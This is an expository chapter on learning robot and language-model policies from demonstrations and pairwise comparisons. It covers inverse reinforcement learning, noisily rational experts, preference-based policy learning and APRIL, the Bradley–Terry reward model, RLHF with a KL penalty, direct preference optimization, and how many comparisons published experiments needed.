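She could steer the robot by remote control instead, so that the recording contains only movements the robot can make, but then she has to manage all its joints herself. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) writes that people rarely give robots near-optimal demonstrations, partly for this reason. He turned to comparisons because he considered them more reliable.

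### Does she have to be nearly optimal?

Inverse reinforcement learning methods arguably need less from the demonstrator than the optimal behaviour that textbook definitions assume. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as the textbooks do. But Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to collect some reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and their bound holds however bad the demonstrator is.

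The objection is correct, but a guarantee of matching a bad demonstrator is of little use. To guarantee doing better than she does, a method has to make a further assumption about her mistakes or about the task.

#### Random mistakes

One common assumption is that she is *noisily rational*: she makes mistakes at random, and makes costly ones less often. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return she can get after taking action a in state s. The probability that she takes action a is then proportional to

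exp(η·Q(s, a))

The number η measures how reliable she is. At zero, she acts completely at random, and as η grows, she comes closer to always taking the best action.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat both the reward and η as unknown. They build on work by Ramachandran and Amir, who inferred a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward function. The program draws a random reward function and a random η, then calculates how likely a demonstrator with those values would be to produce the recorded actions. It is more likely to keep guesses that make those actions probable. After repeating this 10,000 times, the program has a good estimate of the reward. The robot then follows the best policy for that reward, without copying the demonstrator's mistakes.

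They tested the method on randomly generated environments, including mazes, with 100 runs per setting. The basic version did better than the demonstrator throughout, even when the demonstrator was already close to optimal. Three older methods, including Ng and Russell's, brought no improvement on average. But the demonstrators were programs whose mistakes followed the assumed formula exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how often people's mistakes follow it.

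In the row of states, the assumption can explain an occasional wrong turn but not a consistent pattern of them. Suppose the demonstrator wants to reach state 10, which is worth 1, and η is 10. Going right from state 6 gives a return of 0.66 and going left gives 0.53, so she turns back with a probability of about 22%, and a single turn could easily be a mistake. The chance that she turns back ten times in a row is about one in three million. Lowering η cannot raise this above one in 1,024, because the formula never makes the worse of two actions more likely than the better one. A reward for being in states 5 and 6 explains her behaviour far better, so the program would infer that she likes being there.

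#### A demonstrator who is still learning

People also make mistakes because they are new to a task. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. A recommendation system that treated her early choices as optimal would get her taste wrong.

They consider two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out what such a learner likes best by assuming that her most recent action is the best one. In the simplest setting, where she faces the same choice at every step, the observer's total loss from following this rule is at most her own total loss plus 1.

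But the observer cannot in general work out how much she values the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every prediction method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the method's errors never shrink to zero. For example, if someone ends up watching only thrillers, the observer may not be able to tell whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

The second kind of learner chooses by applying the noisily rational formula to her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates gradually become correct. Her choices reveal more because she still sometimes chooses the worse options. If her reliability is 1 and she settles into watching three thrillers for every comedy, a thriller is worth about 1.1 more to her than a comedy, since e^1.1 is about 3. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards by counting her choices in this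 way, if the observer knows her reliability and the sum of the rewards.

Both results require that she eventually learns the task. The demonstrator who turns back at state 6 never learns it, and neither does a weak expert who lacks the ability altogether. Recordings of the weak expert's attempts may contain no good behaviour, although she could add information by ranking them.

#### Knowing which features are good

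In 2007, Syed and Schapire found a way to beat even a demonstrator who never improves. They assume the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. The designer then writes each feature so that more is better, for example "not in a collision", and no weight can be negative.

They treat learning as a game. The robot chooses a policy ψ, which may be a mixture. An opponent chooses the weights, which add up to 1, and tries to make the robot look as bad as possible next to the demonstrator. The best margin the robot can secure is

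v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

This number is never negative, because the robot can always match the demonstrator. It is positive if some policy beats her on every feature. The algorithm repeatedly moves weight towards the features on which the robot does worst relative to her, and computes the best policy for the new weights. In the row of states, progress is the only feature, so its weight must be 1. The robot goes to state 10 and beats the demonstrator by 6.51 − 4.41 = 2.10, and nobody has to inspect a list of policies.

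Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Who is driving | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
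| Abbeel and Ng's method, taught by the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, taught by the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, taught by the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, taught by the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

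The last two rows are identical, so the robot taught by the bad demonstrator drove no better than a robot with no demonstrator. Its good driving therefore came from the signs of the features.

If the designer does not know a feature's sign, she can include both the feature and its opposite. But no policy can beat the demonstrator on both, so v* falls to zero and the robot goes back to imitating the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that Syed and Schapire's method never beat the demonstrator in their experiments, and they suggest that it is too cautious because it prepares for the worst case. Their choice of features may also have caused a similar problem. They used the time spent in each state, and a robot that spends more time in one state must spend less in another, so it can never beat the demonstrator on every feature.

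The method therefore relies on part of a hand-designed reward instead of the demonstrator's skill. This part is easy to supply for highway driving, where collisions are obviously bad. For a swarm robot, someone would have to know whether a higher reading on one of its infrared sensors is good or bad for the group.

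## How can a policy be learned from comparisons alone?

Someone who wants to train a swarm robot may have no reward, no demonstration and no list of useful features. Akrour and colleagues designed preference-based policy learning for this case. The method repeats four steps:

1. The robot carries out a policy while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks this behaviour against the ones she has already seen.
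3. A program fits a utility estimate to all her rankings so far.
4. The robot searches for a policy that does well on the utility estimate and differs from the earlier ones. It then returns to step 1 and shows her that policy.

To limit the expert's work, Akrour and colleagues aimed for a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings in total. Most of the trial and error therefore happens in step 4, where the robot scores its own attempts with the utility estimate. In their maze experiment, the robot tried 70 policies for every one it showed the expert.

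The loop needs two behaviours to start. Neural networks with random weights mostly produce dull behaviours, which are hard to rank against each other. The robot therefore generates a set of random policies and first shows the one with the most varied sensor readings and movements. It then shows the one that differs most from the first.

### Describing a behaviour

The utility estimate needs a description of a behaviour as its input. In the 2011 experiments, the policy was a neural network with 121 weights. It turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors, which set the robot's speed and rate of turning. The simplest description would be the list of 121 weights, since they determine the policy completely.

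But the expert judges what the robot does, and nearly identical weights can produce very different behaviour. If a small change in the weights makes the robot turn right instead of left at the first wall, it may end up in a dead end instead of the corridor that leads to the goal. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. If we reorder the neurons in the hidden layer, together with their connections, the list of weights changes but the robot drives exactly as before. The program can therefore learn little about similar sets of weights from her verdict on one set. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the utility estimate to the weights in the maze task, the robot learned no faster than it did without an estimate.

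They instead used a record that every robot can keep. At each time step, the robot logs its sensor readings and motor commands as a list of numbers. A program sorts these lists into clusters as they arrive. It compares each new list with the centres of the existing clusters. If the list differs from every centre by more than a threshold ε in at least one number, it becomes the centre of a new cluster. The description of a behaviour, μ, is the share of time the robot spent in each cluster:

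μ[i] = (number of time steps within ε of centre i) / (total number of time steps)

For example, a robot might have one sensor, which reads 0 in open space and 1 at a wall, and one motor with speeds from 0 to 1. Its log for four steps is (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9), and ε is 0.45. The first entry starts a cluster, and the second and fourth entries join it. The third entry is too different, so it starts another. The description is (0.75, 0.25), because the robot spent three quarters of its time driving fast in the open and a quarter driving slowly along a wall.

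These shares resemble the feature expectations of Abbeel and Ng, but nobody has to choose the features, know what a cluster means, or know whether it is good or bad for the swarm. When the robot discovers a new cluster, the program gives all earlier behaviours a share of 0 in it, so the old rankings remain usable.

The description leaves out the order of events, so a robot that finds the exit and then explores gets the same description as one that explores and then finds the exit. It also loses differences between places. In the maze, all places far from a wall gave similar infrared readings and fell into the same clusters. A smaller ε separates more situations, but the number of clusters grows exponentially with the precision. With ε at 0.45, the robot in the experiments had fewer than 1,000 clusters.

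### From rankings to scores

The utility estimate J gives each cluster a weight and adds up the weighted shares:

J(μ) = w·μ = w₁·μ[1] + w₂·μ[2] + …

The weights should give higher scores to the behaviours that the expert ranked higher. The program finds them with a *ranking support vector machine*, which solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w·μᵢ − w·μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which she ranked behaviour i above behaviour j

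Without the ξ terms, each constraint would require the better behaviour to score at least 1 more than the worse one. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because the scores have no natural unit. ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which a pair falls short of this gap. Allowing shortfalls means that some weights satisfy the constraints even when the rankings contradict each other, and C sets how heavily the shortfalls are penalised.

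Many sets of weights usually satisfy all the rankings, and the term ½‖w‖² selects among them by keeping the weights small. To get a gap of 1 from small weights, the program must use clusters in which the two behaviours differ a lot. With large weights, it could get the same gap from a tiny difference that may be due to chance in one run.

We can work out the solution by hand for the row of ten states. Akrour and colleagues use such a row to analyse their method, with a simpler description in which μ[k] is 1 if the robot visited state k and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot has shown three behaviours, which got as far as states 2, 5 and 9, and the expert prefers runs that get further.

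The run to state 5 differs from the run to state 2 only in states 3, 4 and 5, so the weights of these three states must add up to at least 1. Likewise, the weights of states 6 to 9 must add up to at least 1. The run to state 9 then automatically beats the run to state 2.

The smallest weights that satisfy these conditions are spread evenly. A weight of 1 on state 3 alone would add 1 to ‖w‖², but a weight of 1/3 on each of the three states adds only 3·(1/3)² = 1/3. The weights on states 1, 2 and 10 are zero because they would not help with any ranking.

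| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The three behaviours score 0, 1 and 2, in the order the expert gave. The estimate also works for some behaviours she has never seen. A run to state 7 scores 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, which correctly places it between the runs to states 5 and 9.

The weights depend on which runs the robot showed her, so they do not measure how much she values each state. State 4 has a higher weight than state 7 only because the first two runs ended three states apart and the next two ended four states apart. If the robot had shown only the runs to states 2 and 9, every state from 3 to 9 would have a weight of 1/7.

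State 10 has a weight of zero because no behaviour so far has visited it, so a run to state 10 scores 2, the same as the run to state 9. If the robot only tried to raise its score, it would have no reason to take the last step.

### Rewarding novelty

The robot searches for its next behaviour with an *evolution strategy*, a form of trial and error. In the experiments, it made seven copies of its current best network and made small random changes to each copy's weights. It ran all seven, computed their descriptions and kept the best network. In the maze, it did this ten times before showing the expert the result.

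To decide which network is best, the robot adds a bonus for novelty to the utility estimate:

F(μ) = J(μ) + α·E(μ)

E(μ) measures how much the behaviour differs from the most similar one that the expert has already seen. For two behaviours, let a be the number of clusters that only the first one visits, b the number that only the second one visits, and c the number that both visit. Their difference is

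Δ = (a + b − c) / (√(a + c)·√(b + c))

It is −1 when both behaviours visit the same clusters, and higher when they overlap less.

For another run to state 9, E is −1, because the expert has already seen that behaviour. For a run to state 10, the most similar earlier behaviour is the run to state 9. The two runs share nine states and differ in one, so E is (1 − 9)/(√10·√9), or about −0.84. The totals are 2 − α for another run to state 9 and 2 − 0.84α for the run to state 10, so the run to state 10 scores higher for any positive α. Once the expert ranks that run first, state 10 gets a weight of 1 and the run scores 3.

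If α is too large, a novel behaviour can outscore a better one. A robot that never leaves state 1 has a utility of 0, and its E is also 0 because it overlaps so little with the earlier runs. When α is above about 2.4, this robot has the highest total. Akrour and colleagues therefore adjust α during training, raising it each time the robot shows an improved behaviour and lowering it by a smaller factor after each failure.

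They also proved that the method solves the row of states. The policy is a list of N choices between left and right, and a random variant flips each choice with probability 1/N. A variant has at least a 1/(e·N) chance of getting exactly one state further than the best policy so far, or about 1 in 27 for ten states. If α is small enough, the robot will then select that variant and show it to the expert. The proof depends on the row's layout, where getting one state further is always an improvement. In a maze, the robot may have to move away from the goal before it can get closer.

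### Choosing what to show next

The novelty bonus rewards every unfamiliar behaviour equally, whether or not the expert is likely to prefer it. A year later, Akrour and colleagues replaced the sum of utility and novelty with a single criterion in an algorithm called APRIL (*active preference-learning based reinforcement learning*). In APRIL, the expert compares each new behaviour only with the best one so far.

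The support vector machine settles on one set of weights, but other sets fit the same rankings. In the row, state 10 could have a weight of 5 or −5 without contradicting any verdict. APRIL considers all the weights that are consistent with the past verdicts, a set known as the *version space*. Write u for the description of a new run and u* for the description of the best run so far. The *expected utility of selection* of the new run is the average, over all weights w in the version space, of the better of the two scores:

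EUS(u) = average of max(w·u, w·u*)

The formula takes the better score because the robot can keep whichever run the expert prefers. If she dislikes the new run, she has lost some time, but the robot still has the old one.

The new run splits the version space into two parts. In W⁺, the weights give the new run a higher score than the best run so far, and in W⁻ they do not. This gives

EUS(u) = P(W⁺)·(average of w·u over W⁺) + P(W⁻)·(average of w·u* over W⁻)

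When a policy involves chance, APRIL averages this value over several of its runs.

Computing these averages exactly is impractical, because there may be hundreds of weights and each can take any value. APRIL makes two approximations.

The first replaces each average with a single set of weights. The program adds a hypothetical preference for the new run to the expert's real preferences and solves the support vector problem again. The solution, w⁺, lies roughly in the middle of W⁺. The program then repeats this with the opposite preference to obtain w⁻.

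The second approximation estimates how likely each verdict is. Let G⁺ and G⁻ be the values of the support vector objective, ½‖w‖² + C·Σ ξ, for the two solutions. A high value means that the program needed large weights or had to violate some rankings to fit the assumed verdict. Few sets of weights are then compatible with it, so APRIL treats the verdict as unlikely:

AEUS(u) = (1/G⁺)·(w⁺·u) + (1/G⁻)·(w⁻·u*)

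Suppose the best run so far reached state 9 and the robot is considering a run to state 10. If the expert prefers the new run, state 10 gets a weight of 1 and the robot's best run scores 3. If she does not, state 10 gets a weight of −1 and the robot keeps its old run, which scores 2. The objective is about 0.79 in both cases, so the two verdicts count as equally likely and the average score is 2.5.

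A run to state 4 would be a worse choice. For the expert to prefer it to the run to state 9, state 5 would need a weight of −2, and states 3 and 4 would need weights of 1.5. The objective is 4.4 for this verdict and 0.29 for the opposite one, so the run to state 4 has a 6% chance of being preferred and an average of 2.06. The robot chooses the run to state 10 without needing a separate bonus for novelty.

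These averages use factors scaled to add up to 1, as probabilities do. Akrour and colleagues' printed formula omits this scaling and would favour the run to state 4 in this example, by 7.5 to 6.3. Their approximation also lacks the guarantees of the exact criterion, although it came close to a much more laborious estimate in their tests on artificial problems.

APRIL aims to find a good policy, and models the expert accurately only as far as that helps. To learn as much as possible about her preferences, the robot should ask questions that rule out half of the version space whichever way she answers, but such a question may well compare two bad runs. For example, comparing runs to states 3 and 4 would show whether she likes state 4, but would not help a robot that has already reached state 9. Under the expected utility of selection, an answer is valuable only if it might give the robot a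 better run than the one it has. The utility estimate can therefore remain wrong about most behaviours, as long as it leads the robot to better ones.

This approach needs the expert's verdicts to be mostly consistent, because otherwise there may be no weights that fit them all. Akrour and colleagues assumed that such weights would always exist, because the robot has far more clusters than verdicts. In their later work on programming by feedback, they replaced the version space with a probability distribution that allows for mistakes.

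### The Bradley–Terry model

Most systems today turn comparisons into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats every verdict as partly a matter of chance. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. It has long been used to rate players and teams from the results of their matches. If behaviours A and B have values r_A and r_B, the probability that the expert prefers A is

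P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If the values are equal, she prefers A half the time. If A is worth 1 more, she prefers it about 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3 more, about 95% of the time. The noisily rational demonstrator follows the same formula when she chooses between two actions and her reliability η is 1.

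The probabilities depend only on the differences between values. Adding 5 to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

To fit the model, a program looks for the values that make the expert's actual verdicts as probable as possible. If her verdicts are independent, their joint probability, called the *likelihood*, is the product of the individual probabilities. Programs usually minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

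loss = −Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred behaviour's value is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

The Bradley–Terry model makes better use of inconsistent answers than the ranking support vector machine. If an expert compares the same two behaviours ten times and prefers A six times, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by log(6/4), or about 0.41. If she prefers A nine times, it puts A ahead by log(9/1), or about 2.2. With a high C, the support vector machine puts A ahead by 1 in both cases, so its result reflects which behaviour she preferred more often but not the size of the majority.

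However, if she prefers A all ten times, the Bradley–Terry model has no best-fitting gap between the values of A and B, because a larger gap always makes her verdicts more probable. The program then needs another way to limit the values, such as a penalty on large weights like the one in the support vector machine.

The model also assumes that all behaviours can be placed on a single scale. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of values can reproduce circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors.

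### Fitting a reward model

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own value. This works for tennis players, who play many matches, but it gives no value to a behaviour that nobody has compared with anything. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, computes the value from the behaviour itself, so it can score behaviours that the expert has never seen, as the weighted clusters could.

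Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a network that took what the agent observed and did at one moment and returned a reward for it. The value of a clip was the sum of these rewards. For two clips, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / (exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2))

where r̂ is the network's reward for one moment. The expert watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. She could choose one, call them equal or say that she could not compare them. If she called them equal, the training counted half a vote for each clip, and if she could not compare them, it left the pair out.

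Three processes ran side by side:

- The agent acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changed its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
- The program picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a person.
- The program adjusted the reward model to fit all the verdicts so far.

The loop of showing, judging, fitting and searching stays the same, but the search is far more efficient. The 2011 evolution strategy had to run a whole policy to get one score. Such methods typically work for policies with fewer than about a hundred parameters, according to Wirth and colleagues. A reward for every moment lets the program use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which can train much larger networks.

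Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the verdicts, then asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have chosen questions by the expected value of the answer, and they cited APRIL as an example of that approach. Disagreement between models shows where the estimate is uncertain, but not whether resolving the uncertainty would improve the policy. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

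The person has to keep judging while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes ended up in situations that the reward model had not been trained to score. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies became very long.

Robotics researchers still use this loop, though the expert is no longer always a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot arm attempts a task, and the judge, an AI model that can interpret images, either compares two scenes from the attempts or ranks a larger group. The program then updates the reward model and the policy in turn. For larger groups, it uses the *Plackett–Luce model*, an extension of Bradley–Terry that treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best item, then the best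 of those that remain, and so on. At each choice, the probability of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its value.

### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the same method to text. The policy is a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action adds the next word or part of a word. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. It writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.

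The reward model is usually a language model too. In the standard design, a small extra layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers train the reward model on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, usually going through the data only once because more passes would make it overfit.

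Reinforcement learning then trains the original language model to write responses with high rewards. For a prompt x and a response y, it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would give it. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting one. If training makes a response ten times as likely as it was, the second term subtracts about 2.3β from its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this penalty keeps the model close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring response every time.

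The penalty has the opposite effect to the 2011 novelty bonus, which rewarded the robot for behaving differently from before. The two methods start from very different policies. A robot with a random network has to find its first useful behaviour, so it gains a lot by exploring. A language model can already write a reasonable response, and a greater danger is that it will learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

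### Skipping the reward model

*Direct preference optimization* trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

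The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. We can then write the probability of each verdict in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and train the model directly to make the verdicts likely:

loss = −Σ log σ( β·log(π(y_preferred|x) / π_ref(y_preferred|x)) − β·log(π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x)) )

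This raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It is much simpler than reinforcement learning because the model does not have to write and score new responses during training.

But it also removes the search for new behaviour from training. In its basic form, the method learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by earlier or different models, and nobody judges what the new model writes. Lambert lists this among the main proposed reasons why such methods may not perform as well as reinforcement learning. Some later versions restore this search by having the current model write new responses during training and collecting new judgements of them.

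## How many comparisons does it take?

Published experiments have used as few as two comparisons, for balancing a pole on a cart, and as many as 5,500, for an Atari video game. The difficulty of the task explains only part of this range. A program that already has an accurate model of how its actions affect the world needs the expert's comparisons only to learn what to aim for, and a few can be enough.

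### Three simulated tasks from 2011

Akrour and colleagues first tested preference-based policy learning in a robot simulator, with a program in place of the expert. The program scored each run and chose the higher-scoring one, but the robot received only these choices. The results are averages over 41 repetitions.

In the maze task, the robot had 2,000 time steps to reach a zone at the far end. A robot that knew the way would need about 1,000. The simulated expert preferred the run that came closer to the zone or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if two runs differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. On average, the robot reached the zone after showing 39 policies. When Akrour and colleagues ran the search without a utility estimate, so that the expert's verdicts steered it directly, the robot had to show 140.

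The utility estimate saves the expert time by filtering out poor policies before she sees them, but the robot made more than 2,500 runs that nobody watched.

Judging 39 policies also takes more than 39 comparisons, because the expert places each new behaviour in a ranking of all the earlier ones. There are 39! possible orders, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so a full ranking without ties takes about log₂(39!) ≈ 154 pairwise comparisons.

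In the second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. Their score was the number of floor tiles that either of them explored while they were within 100 units of each other. Under most policies the robots wander apart and score very little. Here the utility estimate cut the number of policies shown by a factor of about ten.

In the third task, the robot had to reach the opposite corner of a four-by-four grid and stay there. *Novelty search*, which ignores the expert and always tries the policy most unlike the earlier ones, found an optimal policy after about 20 attempts, while preference learning needed about 30. In such a small grid, exploring without guidance is enough to find the goal. But novelty search did not build on this success, and found only two optimal policies within 100 attempts, while preference learning found about 25. In the maze and the two-robot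 task, novelty search did worse than even the direct search.

### One good trajectory against fifteen verdicts

A year later, Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems. One was a year-long version of the chemotherapy task of Zhao and colleagues, where the goal is for the simulated patient to end with a small tumour and low toxicity. The other was *mountain car*, where a car with a weak engine has to build up speed on the slopes of a valley to climb out. A program again computed the verdicts, and the results are averages over 101 repetitions.

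Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after about seven rounds on mountain car. APRIL caught up after 15 rounds on both. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimisation method, did not catch up on either.

Rounds measure different things for the two methods. Inverse reinforcement learning received a complete expert trajectory at the start, so its rounds require only computation. In each APRIL round, the expert gives one verdict, which contains at most one bit of information. A trajectory of 100 steps in mountain car, with three possible actions at each step, can contain up to 100·log₂3 ≈ 158 bits.

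An expert who can produce a good trajectory may well prefer to do so, since it saves her from watching fifteen attempts. For an expert who cannot, the experiment suggests that about fifteen comparisons can replace the demonstration, though it covered only two fairly simple problems.

Inverse reinforcement learning was also at a disadvantage on mountain car. A run ends when the car reaches the top, so the description of a run never includes the top. The program could explain the demonstration only by inferring a penalty for being anywhere but the top.

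### Short clips or whole runs

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used short clips instead of whole runs. The program picks a starting state and shows what two policies would do from there, and the expert chooses the better clip. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, but those for a bicycle-balancing task lasted 300, a few seconds of riding.

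Wilson and colleagues also tested whether choosing the questions carefully helps. In their most thorough method, the program estimates how much each possible answer would change its beliefs about the right policy, and asks the question with the largest expected change. On mountain car, 50 of these questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The random questions often showed two nearly identical clips.

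On two other tasks, the choice of questions made little difference. For the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing itself up into a handstand, 25 random questions were already enough. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues started every clip close to balance, where good riding is easy to tell from bad, because a bicycle that is already out of control falls whatever the rider does. This makes each question useful, but someone has to know in advance which starting states to ask about, and the program needs a simulator that can start from them.

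In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues went back to whole runs. At each step, the user compared one new run with the best so far.

| Task | Verdicts needed | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | 48 |
| Keeping a simulated bicycle upright | 15 | 21 |
| Reaching the target behaviour in a grid of 25 squares | 30 | 21 |
| Moving a Nao humanoid robot to a target posture, 13 states | 10 | 5 |
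| The same with 20 states | 24 | 5 |

The grid took the most verdicts, although it looks easy. The program described each run by the time the agent spent in each of the 25 squares, without recording which squares were neighbours. When a verdict made one square look good, the program therefore learned nothing about the square next to it.

For the pole, the program used nine features, each covering a region of angles and speeds, and it had already learned from 33,000 recorded movements how the pole moves. It needed only two comparisons to learn that upright was the good position.

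Akrour and colleagues point out that Wilson and colleagues' method took about 15 questions on the pole and 20 on the bicycle. But comparing clips takes less time than comparing whole runs. Fifteen pairs of 20-step clips require watching 600 steps, whereas two comparisons of whole runs require watching three runs of up to 3,000 steps each.

### Simulated experts and a real one

Programs made nearly all of these comparisons. The simulated expert of Wilson and colleagues was also much stronger than a weak expert, because it had a near-optimal policy and preferred the clip closer to what that policy would have done. Akrour and colleagues do not say who judged the Nao robot.

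With simulated experts, researchers can repeat an experiment a hundred times and measure the result against a known score. These experiments show that a method works when the verdicts fit its assumptions. They are weaker evidence of how many verdicts a person would have to give, because people get tired, forget earlier runs and may change their minds about what they want.

One early experiment did use a human judge. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag taught an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. After watching each run for 80 time steps, the expert triggered the e-puck's front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, its back sensors if the run was worse, or its side sensors if it was neither. She then put the robot back at the start.

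The robot learned to reach its goal after five verdicts in all five repetitions. In one repetition, the expert mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal. The robot's behaviour got worse, then recovered one round after the mistake.

Five verdicts, each with three possible answers, can distinguish at most 3⁵ = 243 cases. The robot had five actions to choose from in each of 16 states, so there were 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible policies. It could find a good one after so few verdicts because Akrour and colleagues had defined the states by hand and given it a model of what each action leads to. Once it had a rough estimate of which states the expert liked, it could compute how to reach them.

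### Deep networks

The policies in these experiments had at most a few hundred adjustable numbers. The deep networks that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 needed far more training. They learned eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. Each robotics task took 700 human comparisons and each game 5,500, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task.

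The agents never saw the true reward, but Christiano and colleagues used it to measure the results. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robotics tasks. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward was better shaped: it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

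Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant walking-robot task, where human comparisons worked better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

The games were harder:

| Game | Compared with training on the true reward |
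|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Simulated verdicts matched it or came close with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Simulated verdicts nearly reached the same level, but more slowly; with human verdicts, the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Simulated verdicts produced large improvements but never matched it |
| Enduro | Human verdicts did better |

In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Human judges preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, which shaped the reward without anyone writing a bonus for it. On most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

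These human results are less certain than the simulated ones because they come from a single training run per task. One of the researchers also made the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

Christiano and colleagues then taught behaviours for which no reward function was available. The best known is a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers had no score to measure success, so they judged the results themselves by eye and published videos.

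Comparing whole runs, as in APRIL, would have taken about ten times as much human time per verdict as comparing short clips. Longer clips were more informative than short ones, but less informative per frame. Making clips shorter than one or two seconds saved no more time, because people took about as long to judge them. None of these experiments timed the same people demonstrating a task and comparing attempts at it, so they do not show which is less work.

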